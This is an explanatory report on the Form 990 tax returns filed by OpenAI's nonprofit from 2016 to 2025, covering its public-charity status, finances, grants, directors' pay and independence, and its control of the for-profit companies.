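# OpenAI's nonprofit tax returns: what its Form 990 filings since 2016 disclose

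## What is Form 990, and why does OpenAI's nonprofit file it?

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity, a Delaware nonprofit corporation called OpenAI, Inc. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation on 28 October 2025, and it controls the companies that build and sell OpenAI's products. Like most American charities, it must each year file Form 990, a public information return, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. It has filed one for each tax year (the calendar year that a return describes) from 2016 to 2025.

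A Form 990 covers a charity's income, spending, grants, directors, pay and related organizations. The IRS tells preparers in its *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) that some members of the public rely on the form for most or all of their information about a charity.

### The nonprofit and its companies

OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general in a May letter that its founders chose to form a charity because they thought it was the most effective way to pursue their mission. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

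The board concluded that gifts and grants could not pay for OpenAI's work, according to *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* (2024) by the legal scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, and it built a structure that could take private investment. The main entity in this structure was a for-profit limited partnership, OpenAI LP. Its investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns and agreed that the nonprofit's board would govern it. The for-profit dates from 2019, according to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*. In the recapitalisation of October 2025, it became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit), and the nonprofit received equity in it.

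Form 990 covers only the nonprofit. With narrow exceptions, the IRS forbids a charity to combine its figures with those of other organisations in a consolidated return. The charity must, however, include the finances of any wholly owned company that tax law does not treat as separate, plus its share of any partnership's income. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 shows that the partnerships allocated the nonprofit no income or loss that year. The nonprofit therefore reported total revenue of $691,271 in a year when the companies' sales ran to billions of dollars.

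### The form and its schedules

An exempt organisation must file the full Form 990 if its gross receipts for the year are at least $200,000 or its total assets at year-end are at least $500,000. Smaller ones may file a short form or an electronic notice. In some years, OpenAI's nonprofit has met only the asset threshold. For 2022, ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, a page that collects the nonprofit's filings, shows revenue of $44,485 and assets of $18.8 million.

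The core of the form has twelve parts. After a one-page summary and the signature block, the charity describes its programmes and what they accomplished (Part III), then completes a checklist that determines which schedules it must attach (Part IV). Part VI covers governance, including how many directors are independent, who elects them and whether the charity has a conflict-of-interest policy. Part VII lists directors, officers and the best-paid staff, with separate columns for pay from the charity and from related organisations. An organisation is related if it controls the charity, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. Parts VIII to X cover revenue, expenses and the balance sheet.

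The schedules are lettered attachments, each on one subject. Seven of them matter most for the nonprofit.

| Schedule | What the filer reports | The nonprofit for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Why it counts as a public charity, with the supporting arithmetic | Public support of 86.75% |
| B | Large contributors and what they gave | Answered that it did not have to file one |
| I | Grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations, with recipient and purpose | 22 grants, $7,610,333 in all |
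| J | Details of pay, for certain former insiders and for anyone whose total exceeds $150,000 | Three people |
| L | Loans, grants and business dealings with insiders | None to report |
| O | Written explanations; every filer attaches it | Notes on the change of name, elections to the board and review of the return |
| R | Related organisations and dealings with them | 13 entities |

OpenAI's answers on Form 990 change from year to year. For example, ProPublica marks the 2016 and 2017 returns as reporting conflict-of-interest transactions, which Schedule L covers.

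A charity must attach Schedule B, which lists contributors, or certify that it doesn't have to, according to the IRS's *Filing tips for Form 990 (tax years 2008 and later)*. The schedule generally covers contributors who gave $5,000 or more. Unlike a private foundation, a public charity may remove contributors' names and addresses from the copy it shows the public, though the IRS still receives them. OpenAI's nonprofit had no contributors to list under the $5,000 rule for 2024, because its contributions totaled $4,433.

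### Deadlines, signatures and public copies

A charity that reports by calendar year must file by 15 May of the following year. Filing Form 8868 automatically extends the deadline by six months, to 15 November, and a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next business day. OpenAI's nonprofit uses the extension. Sam Altman signed its 2024 return on Monday 17 November 2025, which was the deadline because 15 November fell on a Saturday.

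The return for tax year 2017 took longer. It was signed on 12 March 2019, more than fourteen months after the year ended and almost four months after the extension would have run out. This doesn't prove that the nonprofit filed late, because a charity can amend a return and sign it again. The IRS can fine an organisation $25 a day for filing late, up to $13,000, if its receipts are as small as the nonprofit's were in 2024. An organisation that files nothing for three years in a row loses its tax exemption.

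The delay can mislead readers. The 2024 return carries the name "OpenAI Foundation" because Altman signed it 20 days after the name change, but its balance sheet is dated 31 December 2024, ten months before the recapitalisation. The return therefore excludes the equity the nonprofit received in that deal.

An authorised officer must sign the return under penalties of perjury, declaring it "true, correct, and complete" to the best of their knowledge and belief. Wilfully filing a fraudulent return can bring a fine or prison. The figures are therefore more reliable than those in a press release, though less reliable than audited accounts. For 2024, the nonprofit reported that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed its financial statements, but that nobody had audited them. The board's audit committee, made up of independent directors, approved the return before all the directors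 received it.

A charity must let anyone inspect its returns, and must either supply copies on request or post them online. The IRS also releases returns in bulk. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, posts OpenAI's filings for 2016 to 2024 in its free Nonprofit Explorer database, but cautions that an amended return may be missing. The right of inspection does not cover every document. OpenAI wrote "No documents available to the public except as required by law" in the space for explaining how the public can see its governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements.

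### Why Form 990 and not Form 990-PF

US tax law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. A private foundation typically gets its money from one family or company, and the law regulates it closely. A public charity has broad support, or is a church, school, hospital or other favoured type, and faces lighter rules. The law presumes that a charity is a private foundation unless it shows otherwise. Private foundations of any size file Form 990-PF, according to an IRS chart. Public charities file Form 990.

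The nonprofit rests its claim on public support. Part II of Schedule A contains the public support test, which adds up five years of income and finds what share came from the public:

public support percentage = (contributions − large private donors' excess) ÷ total support

A charity passes at one third. Total support is contributions plus investment income such as interest, dividends and rent, along with a few items that were zero here. These are the figures in the nonprofit's 2024 return:

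| Year | Contributions | Investment income |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $96,633 |
| 2021 | $3,066 | $8,662 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $42,874 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $340,089 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $686,838 |
| Total | $7,693,730 | $1,175,096 |

The two totals add up to $8,868,826 of total support. The nonprofit subtracted nothing for large donors, so its public support was the full $7,693,730, or 86.75% of the total.

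The subtraction prevents one rich donor's gifts from counting as broad public support. A private donor's gifts over the five years count as public support only up to 2% of total support, or about $177,000 here. If a private donor had given the nonprofit $1 million, about $823,000 would have been excluded from the numerator, but the full $1 million would have stayed in the denominator. The cap doesn't apply to gifts from government bodies or other publicly supported charities.

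The zero on that line is therefore hard to explain. Nearly all the contributions arrived in two of the five years. If they came from private donors and none of those donors exceeded the cap, there must have been at least 44 of them, most giving close to the maximum. Perhaps more likely, the money came from other public charities, whose gifts count in full. Gifts from a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, would normally count in full too. The charity legally owns the money in the account, so the gift is normally the charity's, even when a single wealthy person chose the recipient. It is also possible that the preparer made an error.

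"Unusual grants" do not explain the result either. Charities may leave them out of the test, but the contributions on Schedule A for 2020 and 2023 equal the full amounts that ProPublica lists for those years, so the nonprofit left nothing out. It wrote nothing in the space for explanations, and the reason is not clear from the return.

If one private donor had supplied all the contributions of 2020 and 2023, public support would be only about $186,000, or 2% of the total, and the nonprofit would fail the public support test by a wide margin. Its status as a public charity therefore depends on who its donors were, but a public charity may omit donors' names from the public copy of its return.

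In the previous year's filing, the nonprofit reported 98.78% for the five years to 2023, which included 2019, when contributions were $33.58 million. With a percentage that high, almost nothing can have been subtracted for that period either. The percentage fell to 86.75% the following year, mostly because 2019 dropped out of the five-year window while interest on the nonprofit's cash grew.

### Did the nonprofit become a private foundation?

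After the recapitalisation, some commentators speculated that the nonprofit had become a private foundation. Its new name suggests this, but "foundation" has no fixed meaning in tax law and many public charities use the word. The facts also lend the idea some support, because the nonprofit now looks much like a foundation funded by one company's shares. It makes grants, takes in few donations and owes nearly all its wealth to a stake of about 26% in the company.

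Ellen Aprill, a tax scholar at UCLA School of Law, disagrees. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, she argues that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) also describes it as legally a public charity, despite its name.

The way Schedule A calculates public support helps explain how such a rich organisation can pass the test. The calculation covers support received over five years and excludes both a charity's assets and its gains from selling them, so a rise in the value of the stake doesn't affect the result. Receiving the new equity would sharply lower the public support percentage if it counted as a gift from one company, because the 2% cap would exclude nearly all of it. But the nonprofit already had a right to the partnership's profits above the investors'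 caps, and exchanging one interest for another is not ordinarily a gift.

Dividends, by contrast, would lower the percentage, because they count in the denominator but not the numerator. From 2021 to 2024, the nonprofit received about $5.03 million in contributions and $1.08 million in investment income. If it received no gifts the next year, roughly $9 million of dividends and interest would lower the percentage to one third. That is less than 0.01% of a $130 billion holding. The margin above one third is therefore less secure than the 86.75% in the 2024 return suggests.

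The nonprofit would not immediately lose its status if it failed the public support test. A charity that passed the year before still qualifies for the current year. One with at least 10% public support can argue that its facts and circumstances qualify it, and Part III of the schedule offers a separate test. The nonprofit would have to switch to Form 990-PF only if it qualified in none of these ways.

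If it were reclassified as a private foundation, OpenAI's nonprofit would have to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. On that amount, the required distribution would be more than $8 billion a year. Because the holding is mostly shares, the nonprofit would probably have to sell some or give them away.

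The nonprofit might have to sell shares in any case. The rules on business holdings generally stop a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and the nonprofit's 26% stake would exceed that limit. Both rules have exceptions, for assets that a foundation uses directly in its charitable work and for businesses functionally related to it. The nonprofit could argue that its stake qualifies, since it maintains that its companies must pursue its mission. A lot of money would depend on whether the stake counts as an investment or as a tool of the charity. Private foundations also pay a tax on investment income and are allowed to do very little business with their insiders.

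Critics object to the nonprofit's current classification as a public charity. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a nonprofit of this size with no duty to distribute its resources deserves everyone's attention. Aprill accepts that the nonprofit is a public charity under current law, but she questions some of the rules that apply to both public charities and private foundations, and would therefore still apply if the nonprofit were reclassified.

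## Where did the nonprofit's money come from, and where did it go?

Donors gave the nonprofit about $130.5 million from 2016 to 2019, and most of it went to running a research laboratory. After the for-profit partnership took over the research in 2019, the nonprofit became a small grantmaker funded by its savings. It had less than $15 million at the end of 2024. A year later, after the recapitalisation, it reported a stake in OpenAI worth about $167 billion.

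| Tax year | Contributions | Total revenue | Expenses | Total assets at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $13,784,637 | $13,807,074 | $11,237,676 | $2,662,055 |
| 2017 | $33,228,555 | $33,228,665 | $28,668,228 | $10,488,224 |
| 2018 | $49,917,797 | $49,968,631 | $51,549,009 | $25,926,281 |
| 2019 | $33,580,000 | $31,932,729 | $3,332,917 | $31,040,138 |
| 2020 | $2,661,461 | $3,481,784 | $12,990,543 | $21,376,567 |
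| 2021 | $3,066 | $11,728 | $1,389,564 | $19,976,363 |
| 2022 | $1,611 | $44,485 | $1,294,149 | $18,795,584 |
| 2023 | $5,023,159 | $5,363,248 | $2,866,846 | $22,678,253 |
| 2024 | $4,433 | $691,271 | $7,775,308 | $14,665,036 |
| 2025 | | | | about $167 billion |

ProPublica extracted the figures for 2016 to 2024 from the returns, and its collection ends with 2024. The 2025 figure comes from press coverage of the newest return. It counts shares and rights to shares, but not cash.

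### A laboratory funded by donations

Contributions made up at least 99.8% of the nonprofit's revenue in each of its first three years. Its spending rose from $11.2 million to $51.5 million over the same period.

At first, the nonprofit spent most of its money on staff. Salaries, excluding benefits and payroll taxes, were $6.7 million in 2016, or 59% of all expenses. They more than doubled to $14.6 million in 2017, then fell to $13.2 million in 2018, when they were 26% of expenses. Other costs rose from $4.6 million in 2016 to $14.0 million in 2017 and $38.4 million in 2018.

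Computing probably accounts for much of that rise. The 2017 return lists about $7.9 million for cloud computing, more than a quarter of the year's expenses. When OpenAI (2019) announced its for-profit partnership in March 2019, it said the most dramatic AI systems used the most computing power. It expected to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and AI supercomputers. By the end of 2018, the nonprofit had raised less than $100 million.

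At the end of 2018, the nonprofit's assets exceeded its liabilities by only $2.2 million, enough for about two weeks of spending at that year's rate.

The split in contributions between 2017 and 2018 depends partly on accounting. According to OpenAI's *Schedule O* for 2018, a donor pledged $20 million to the nonprofit in 2017 but paid it in 2018. The gift is counted in the 2018 tax return but in the 2017 financial statements. If the returns had followed the financial statements, contributions would have peaked in 2017 rather than 2018, with about $53.2 million in 2017 and $29.9 million in 2018.

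### The $1 billion pledge

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it announced that its backers had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that in the next few years. The contributions on the returns for 2016 to 2019 add up to $130,510,989, or 13% of the pledge.

OpenAI's web page about its structure gives total donations to the nonprofit as about $130.5 million. This matches the sum for the first four years but leaves out $2.7 million from 2020 and $5.0 million from 2023. With those included, donors had given $138.2 million by the end of 2024.

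The returns do not make clear what happened to the other $870 million or so. The backers may have broken binding promises, or they may only have stated an intention to give. The 2020 balance sheet lists no pledges still owed to the nonprofit, but this is weak evidence for the second explanation, because the 2017 return also left out the $20 million pledge that arrived the following year.

The shortfall mattered less while the laboratory was small. At the 2018 rate of spending, $1 billion would have lasted more than 19 years, but it would have covered little of the billions that in 2019 OpenAI expected to need.

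### The negative numbers of 2019

In 2019, the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51.5 million to $3.3 million, even though donors gave another $33.6 million. The laboratory's work continued, but the new partnership was now paying for most of it.

Two of the entries for that year are below zero. ProPublica shows "other salaries and wages" of −$1,264,221 and "other revenue" of −$2,647,271.

The return reports −$1.26 million on the wage line. An employer can't pay negative wages, so the nonprofit must have subtracted something from that line. The return also lists five employees, none of them officers, whom the nonprofit itself paid a total of about $892,000, so it must have subtracted at least $2.1 million.

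The most likely explanation is that the partnership paid the nonprofit back for staff they shared. OpenAI's 2020 return shows that OpenAI LP reimbursed the nonprofit $3,887,133 that year, the sum of the amounts it lists for shared facilities ($3,195,448) and shared staff ($691,685). The reimbursement was larger than the nonprofit's total revenue for the year, so the nonprofit must have subtracted the money from its costs instead of counting it as revenue.

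If the nonprofit did the same in 2019 and put the whole credit on one line, that line could easily have gone negative. Total pay and benefits for 2019 were still positive, at $615,645, because other lines included about $1.6 million of benefits, payroll taxes and similar costs.

The negative revenue is harder to explain. A loss on the sale of assets would normally have its own line, and ProPublica shows zero there. The figure may be the nonprofit's share of the partnership's losses. The 2020 return repeats the 2019 figure for comparison, but combines it with $1 million of rental income and includes no explanation.

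The $3.3 million therefore understates what the nonprofit's activities cost in 2019. It is probably the part that the partnership did not cover.

### Living on savings, 2020 to 2024

The nonprofit started 2020 with net assets of $30.8 million, most of it in cash. Over the next five years it took in $9.6 million and spent $26.3 million, including $20.9 million on grants. Its savings covered the difference, and by the end of 2024 its net assets had fallen to $14.0 million.

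Almost half of the grant money went to one recipient, UBI Charitable in Oakland, California, which received $10 million in 2020. UBI stands for universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need. The return lists the purpose of the grant only as "Support", but the nonprofit reported in its 2024 return that it had sponsored "a comprehensive basic income study". The $10 million was probably for that study.

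The nonprofit's other grants in 2020 totaled about $250,000. The largest went to Black Girls Code ($49,766), the Tides Foundation ($45,556 in two grants), the ACLU Foundation ($42,945) and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund ($36,777). Most of the smaller recipients also worked on civil rights or racial justice.

Grants made up $10.25 million of the $10.9 million in programme expenses reported on the 2020 return. Beside the total, the return describes GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced that year, which could give the impression that the money paid for it. The nonprofit's own bill for cloud computing was $51,337, exactly the value of the computing services that a donor gave it. The return credits the nonprofit with GPT-3 because the nonprofit controlled the partnership that developed the model.

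Besides donations, the nonprofit received $515,000 in rent in 2020, apparently from a tenant outside the OpenAI group, and sold $208,690 of assets to the partnership.

The nonprofit had almost no income in 2021 and 2022, and most of it was interest. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2022 shows that it gave $75,000 in grants in 2021 and $363,333 in 2022. In each year, more than 60% of its spending went to things other than grants and pay.

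Contributions jumped to $5.0 million in 2023, and the nonprofit gave away $2.6 million. The following year it received only $4,433 in contributions but made $7.6 million of grants, most of them for AI safety research at universities. OpenAI's 2024 return lists 22 grants, which fall into these groups:

| Purpose | Amount | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | $4,927,000 | 12 universities and academic institutes, and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group |
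| AI Safety Fund | $1,000,000 | Meridian Prime |
| Other AI safety research | $333,333 | Center for AI Safety |
| Economic opportunity, education, farming and other uses | $1,350,000 | Operation Hope, Turnio, Benefits Data Trust, Digital Green Foundation, Khan Academy and Recidiviz |

Superalignment was OpenAI's name for research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley received the most, at $950,000 each. Stanford, Harvard and Princeton each received between $420,000 and $524,000.

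The superalignment grants of 2024 add up to nearly the $5.0 million that the nonprofit received in 2023, so a donor may have given the money for this purpose. If so, the donor doesn't seem to have made it a formal condition, since the nonprofit classed all its net assets at the end of 2023 as free of donor restrictions.

By 2024, the nonprofit had only one employee. Its management expenses that year, mostly accounting fees, were $103,242, about 1.3% of its spending. They were low because the companies covered so many of its costs, including nearly all the pay of its directors and officers.

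### Why the 2024 balance sheet left out the company

In October 2024, investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion. The nonprofit controlled the company, yet at the end of that year it reported total assets of $14.7 million, less than one ten-thousandth of that sum. Cash made up 96% of the total. The rest was $233,142 of intangible assets and $342,921 of "other assets". (The nonprofit put all its cash on the line for accounts that bear no interest, but it also reported $686,838 of investment income, so that label is probably wrong.)

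The investment lines are all zero. In the schedule on related organisations, the columns for the nonprofit's percentage ownership and its share of the companies' assets are blank.

According to the return, the nonprofit owned "a small investment interest" in the for-profit companies, which it received in exchange for the assets it contributed at the start, and the right to any profits left over above the caps. The return doesn't explain why it gives no value for either, but there are several likely reasons.

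The $157 billion valuation was based on what investors paid for their own interests, which came ahead of the nonprofit's right to leftover profits, so it didn't measure the value of what the nonprofit held. The nonprofit's right would pay out only if OpenAI made enough money to exceed the caps. It could have turned out to be worth a great deal or nothing, and it had no market price because nobody was buying or selling it.

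Second, filers report the book value of their investments on the form, and may use either cost or market value. The nonprofit's cost was its original contribution, and its share of later losses could have reduced that amount to zero.

Third, the general ban on consolidated returns stopped the nonprofit from adding the companies' assets to its own. OpenAI had also designed the structure to keep the companies' activities off the nonprofit's books, which the return lists among the nonprofit's steps to protect its tax exemption.

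Because of this omission, the balance sheets from 2019 to 2024 mostly record the nonprofit's bank balance and are a poor guide to its wealth. The omission is not evidence that the nonprofit broke the rules or that its interest was worthless.

### The 2025 return

The return for 2025 is the first to cover the recapitalisation. The New York Times obtained it and reported its main figures on 1 December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the article at length. At the end of 2025, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion of equity in the for-profit company and rights to about $26.8 billion of further shares.

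The Times ranks the nonprofit as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University, the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

Before the recapitalisation, the nonprofit had a claim on distant profits, which it carried at no value. Afterwards it had shares, which are much easier to value. The increase from $14.7 million to $167 billion therefore does not measure how much the nonprofit gained that year. Some of the change may be a real gain or loss, but nobody can calculate it without knowing what the old claim was worth.

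If the nonprofit's $140.2 billion in equity was a stake of about 26%, the whole company was worth roughly $540 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's share price would reduce the value of the stake by about $14 billion. The Times thought the stake had almost certainly risen in value during 2026, because OpenAI's valuation kept climbing.

The $26.8 billion is even less certain. It appears to be the estimated current value of a warrant, a right to obtain shares later on agreed terms. OpenAI announced at the recapitalisation that the nonprofit would receive significant additional equity if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years, so the nonprofit may never receive the shares.

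### How much of it can the nonprofit spend?

Very little of this wealth was cash. To make cash grants, the nonprofit would have to sell shares, borrow against them, collect dividends or find new donors, though it could also give shares away directly. OpenAI was still a private company at the end of 2025, so the nonprofit could not sell its shares on a stock exchange and would have needed to find buyers or join a sale that the company arranged. The Lilly Endowment also has most of its wealth in one company, the drugmaker Eli Lilly, but it can sell its shares on the open market.

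One percent of the equity was worth $1.4 billion, about ten times what donors had given the nonprofit in total through 2024, so even a small sale would raise a lot of money. Selling a large part of the stake would be harder, because investors set the valuation by trading much smaller amounts and might not pay the same price for tens of billions of dollars' worth of shares.

So far, the nonprofit has given away only a small fraction of its wealth. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025, according to the Times. That was over five times the 2024 total, but only about 0.02% of its $167 billion in wealth. The 2025 grants were also almost three times the nonprofit's net assets at the start of the year, so at least $27 million must have come from new money, unless it had yet to pay some of them.

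Grantmaking sped up in 2026. A Chinese account of the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), reports that the nonprofit had approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the previous eight months and had already paid out hundreds of millions. Those payments far exceed the cash it had at the end of 2024. The return for 2026, due by November 2027, should show whether the money came from selling shares, from the company or from donors.

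## Who ran the nonprofit, what were they paid, and how did it control the companies?

The nonprofit's directors elected one another and controlled every OpenAI business through one wholly owned company. Those businesses have paid most of the directors' and officers' compensation since 2019.

### The board

Form 990 lists everyone who sat on the board at any point in the year, so the returns show who came and went but usually not the dates. These are the changes in the directors whom ProPublica lists:

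| Tax year | Directors listed for the first time | Directors listed as serving for the last time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Sam Altman, Chris Clark, Elon Musk | |
| 2017 | Greg Brockman, Holden Karnofsky | Clark |
| 2018 | Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley, Sue Yoon | Musk |
| 2019 | Reid Hoffman | Yoon |
| 2020 | Shivon Zilis | |
| 2021 | Will Hurd, Helen Toner | Karnofsky |
| 2022 | Ilya Sutskever | |
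| 2023 | Lawrence Summers, Bret Taylor | Brockman, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Sutskever, Toner, Zilis |
| 2024 | Susan Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | |

Musk's 2018 entry reads "Resigned 22118", meaning he left on 21 February 2018, more than a year before OpenAI announced its for-profit partnership. Sutskever, a co-founder, may have joined the board earlier than the table suggests. The returns for 2018 to 2021 give his title as research director, which doesn't show whether he was also on the board.

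In November 2023, the board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left. The return for that year lists 11 directors, who did not all serve at once, and refers to Schedule O for details about all of them except D'Angelo. It also lists Emmett Shear, who was chief executive for a few days and received $3,720. Only two of the nine directors on the 2022 return, Altman and D'Angelo, were on the board at the end of 2024.

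On its 2024 return, OpenAI answers "Yes" to the questions of whether the nonprofit has members and whether they elect its directors. It explains in Schedule O that the members are the directors themselves, who choose their successors and approve changes to the governing documents and certain large transactions. Investors, employees and donors have no vote. Many charities work this way, but few control a company worth billions of dollars.

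### Who paid them

The pay table in Part VII has separate columns for pay from the nonprofit, pay from related organisations, and estimated other compensation from either source, such as health benefits. Sutskever's entries show how the source of pay changed.

| Tax year | Sutskever, from the nonprofit | Sutskever, from related organisations | Sutskever, other | Altman, all three columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
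| 2016 | $1,900,000 | $0 | $12,282 | $0 |
| 2017 | $748,908 | $0 | $14,521 | $0 |
| 2018 | $175,000 | $0 | $15,938 | $0 |
| 2019 | $29,167 | $234,274 | $24,495 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | $0 | $298,372 | $40,467 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $0 | $278,609 | $16,338 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $0 | $312,849 | $21,723 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $0 | $300,000 | $22,201 | $76,001 |
| 2024 | $0 | $108,149 | $11,389 | $113,674 |

Sutskever's $1.9 million in 2016 was about a sixth of the nonprofit's spending that year. Part of it was probably a one-off payment, since his pay fell by more than half in 2017. The next highest-paid person in 2016, the research scientist Ian Goodfellow, received $808,243.

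In 2019, the nonprofit paid Sutskever and Brockman $29,167 each, two months' pay at their 2018 rate of $175,000 a year. The partnership, which OpenAI announced that March, therefore probably took over their pay at the start of that month. Some researchers stayed partly on the nonprofit's payroll for longer. By 2023, its pay table listed no technical staff.

Altman has never received pay from the nonprofit. In 2022, a related organisation paid him $62,400, the lowest salary at which a large California employer could exempt someone from overtime rules that year (twice the $15 minimum wage, for full-time work). His total compensation rose by almost half in 2024, almost entirely because the "other" column went from $11,044 to $48,036. The return doesn't specify what the additional benefits were.

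In 2024, the nonprofit paid $12,933 of the $1.56 million in the first two columns, or less than 1%. All of it went to Clark, by then the nonprofit's treasurer and secretary. According to the return, Clark spent 10 hours a week on the nonprofit and 30 on the companies, yet the nonprofit paid only 7% of his salary, a share OpenAI describes as a conservative estimate of his time. If the hours are right, the companies were covering part of the nonprofit's administrative costs.

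The pay table for 2023 lists $50,000 from the nonprofit for Clark and $3,720 for Shear, but the expense statement shows no spending on pay. The companies may have reimbursed the nonprofit, which then subtracted the money from its costs, as it had in earlier years.

### Pay that the table barely shows

Someone with low pay on Form 990 may still have gained a lot from OpenAI. In 2024, three of the twelve people in the pay table took part in a scheme that gave them profits interests (rights to share in future gains) in a related organisation.

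Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and grants an employee 0.01% of any increase above that value. If the company closed that day and paid out everything it had, the employee would get nothing, so the grant has a "liquidation value" of zero. Under IRS rules, the employee normally owes no tax on receiving it. If the company later grows to $150 billion, the grant is worth $5 million.

The main pay columns use figures from the tax forms that report wages and fees. A partnership interest with no taxable value when granted doesn't appear on those forms, and partners normally report their later gains on a different form. An interest could therefore become worth far more than a salary without changing the figures in these columns.

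Filers are supposed to name the people in such schemes on Schedule J and give the amounts. OpenAI did neither in its 2024 return. It wrote that the interests generally vest over time, as long as the person keeps working there, and were worth $0 at grant. Schedule J has detailed pay entries for Brockman, Clark and Sutskever. They may be the three people concerned, but OpenAI does not confirm this in the return.

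### Were eight of the nine directors independent?

The nonprofit reported nine voting directors at the end of 2024, eight of them independent. The exception must be Altman, who worked 35 hours a week for the companies.

The IRS's instructions for the form set four conditions, which a director must meet for the whole year:

- The director was not a paid officer or employee of the charity or a related organisation.
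- The director did not receive more than $10,000 from them as an independent contractor, leaving aside reasonable pay for serving on the board.
- Neither the director nor a family member had dealings with the charity that it must report on Schedule L, which covers business with insiders.
- Neither of them had dealings with a related organisation that would belong on Schedule L if that organisation had to file one.

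Related organisations paid all eight of these directors in 2024. Summers received $143,702. D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann and Taylor received $140,000 each, and Seligman and Simo $127,500 each. Nakasone and Kolter, who joined later in the year, received $99,030 and $53,494.

Previously, most outside directors received nothing. Zilis, the main exception, received $200,000 from the nonprofit in 2020, then $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022 from related organisations. Hurd received $67,433 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. The 2023 return shows no pay for any outside director.

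The board's job is to make sure the companies put the mission ahead of profit, which could mean delaying a product or dismissing an executive. A director who receives $140,000 a year from those companies has a reason to avoid conflict with the people who run them.

There is a reasonable defense of these payments. The IRS allows charities to pay their directors, and the second condition excludes reasonable board fees. The eight directors' fees came to $971,226, more than the nonprofit's revenue that year, so if the nonprofit had paid them, it would have had less money for grants. The board also controls the companies, so the directors legally have authority over whoever pays them.

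That creates a problem, because directors who control the organization that pays them may be able to set their own fees. The return discloses how the nonprofit or its companies set Altman's and Clark's pay, but not who decided the outside directors' fees.

The return offers some evidence that the fees were for board service, because it lists each outside director as working five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organisations. At five hours a week, $140,000 for a full year is about $540 an hour. If some of the money was for other work at the companies, a director could fail the second condition.

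The fourth condition is the hardest to check. The nonprofit reported no insider dealings of its own, but that does not rule out contracts between the companies and a director's other businesses. Directors must disclose conflicts to the nonprofit every year, and its audit committee oversees the policy, but the return does not include the disclosures.

The count of eight is therefore plausible under the IRS's definition, though the return alone can't prove it. The definition rules out fewer ties than the everyday meaning of "independent" does, so a director can meet all four conditions and still depend on the company for a substantial income.

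### Control without ownership

Schedule R shows how the nonprofit controlled companies in which it held only a small investment. The arrangement was simple at first. OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for tax year 2021, lists three entities. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP LLC, which controlled the partnership, OpenAI LP, which controlled OpenAI LLC.

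"GP" stands for general partner. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business, while the limited partners put in money and share the profits without managing it. Whoever controls the general partner therefore controls the business, even if the limited partners are entitled to almost all the profit.

By 2024, the structure had grown to 13 entities, but OpenAI GP LLC was still at the top:

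| Controlling entity | What it directly controlled in 2024 |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI GP LLC | OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC, Aestas LLC and OpenAI LLC |
| OpenAI Holdings LLC | OAI Corporation |
| OpenAI LLC | OpenAI International Inc, Summerlight Technologies in Canada, and companies in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan and the UK |

The nonprofit owned all of OpenAI GP LLC, which tax law treated as part of the nonprofit. OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Global and Aestas counted as partnerships for tax, and the rest as corporations. The schedule describes the activity of all 13 entities as "Research and Technology", so it doesn't show which of them employed the staff, sold ChatGPT or held the investors' money.

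In both years, the columns for total income and year-end assets are blank for OpenAI GP LLC, and the columns for the nonprofit's share of income, share of assets and percentage ownership are blank for the other entities. According to a note in the 2024 return, the partnerships allocated no income or loss. That explains the missing income figures but not the missing ownership percentages, since even a small investment interest is more than zero. The 2021 schedule has no explanatory note.

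For 2024, the nonprofit answered "No" when asked whether it had a "controlled entity" under section 512(b)(13) of the tax code. That section defines control as owning more than half of a company, so the answer implies that the nonprofit owned no more than half of any of the companies it directed. This is consistent with the rest of the schedule, where the column for the controlling entity is about who directs a company.

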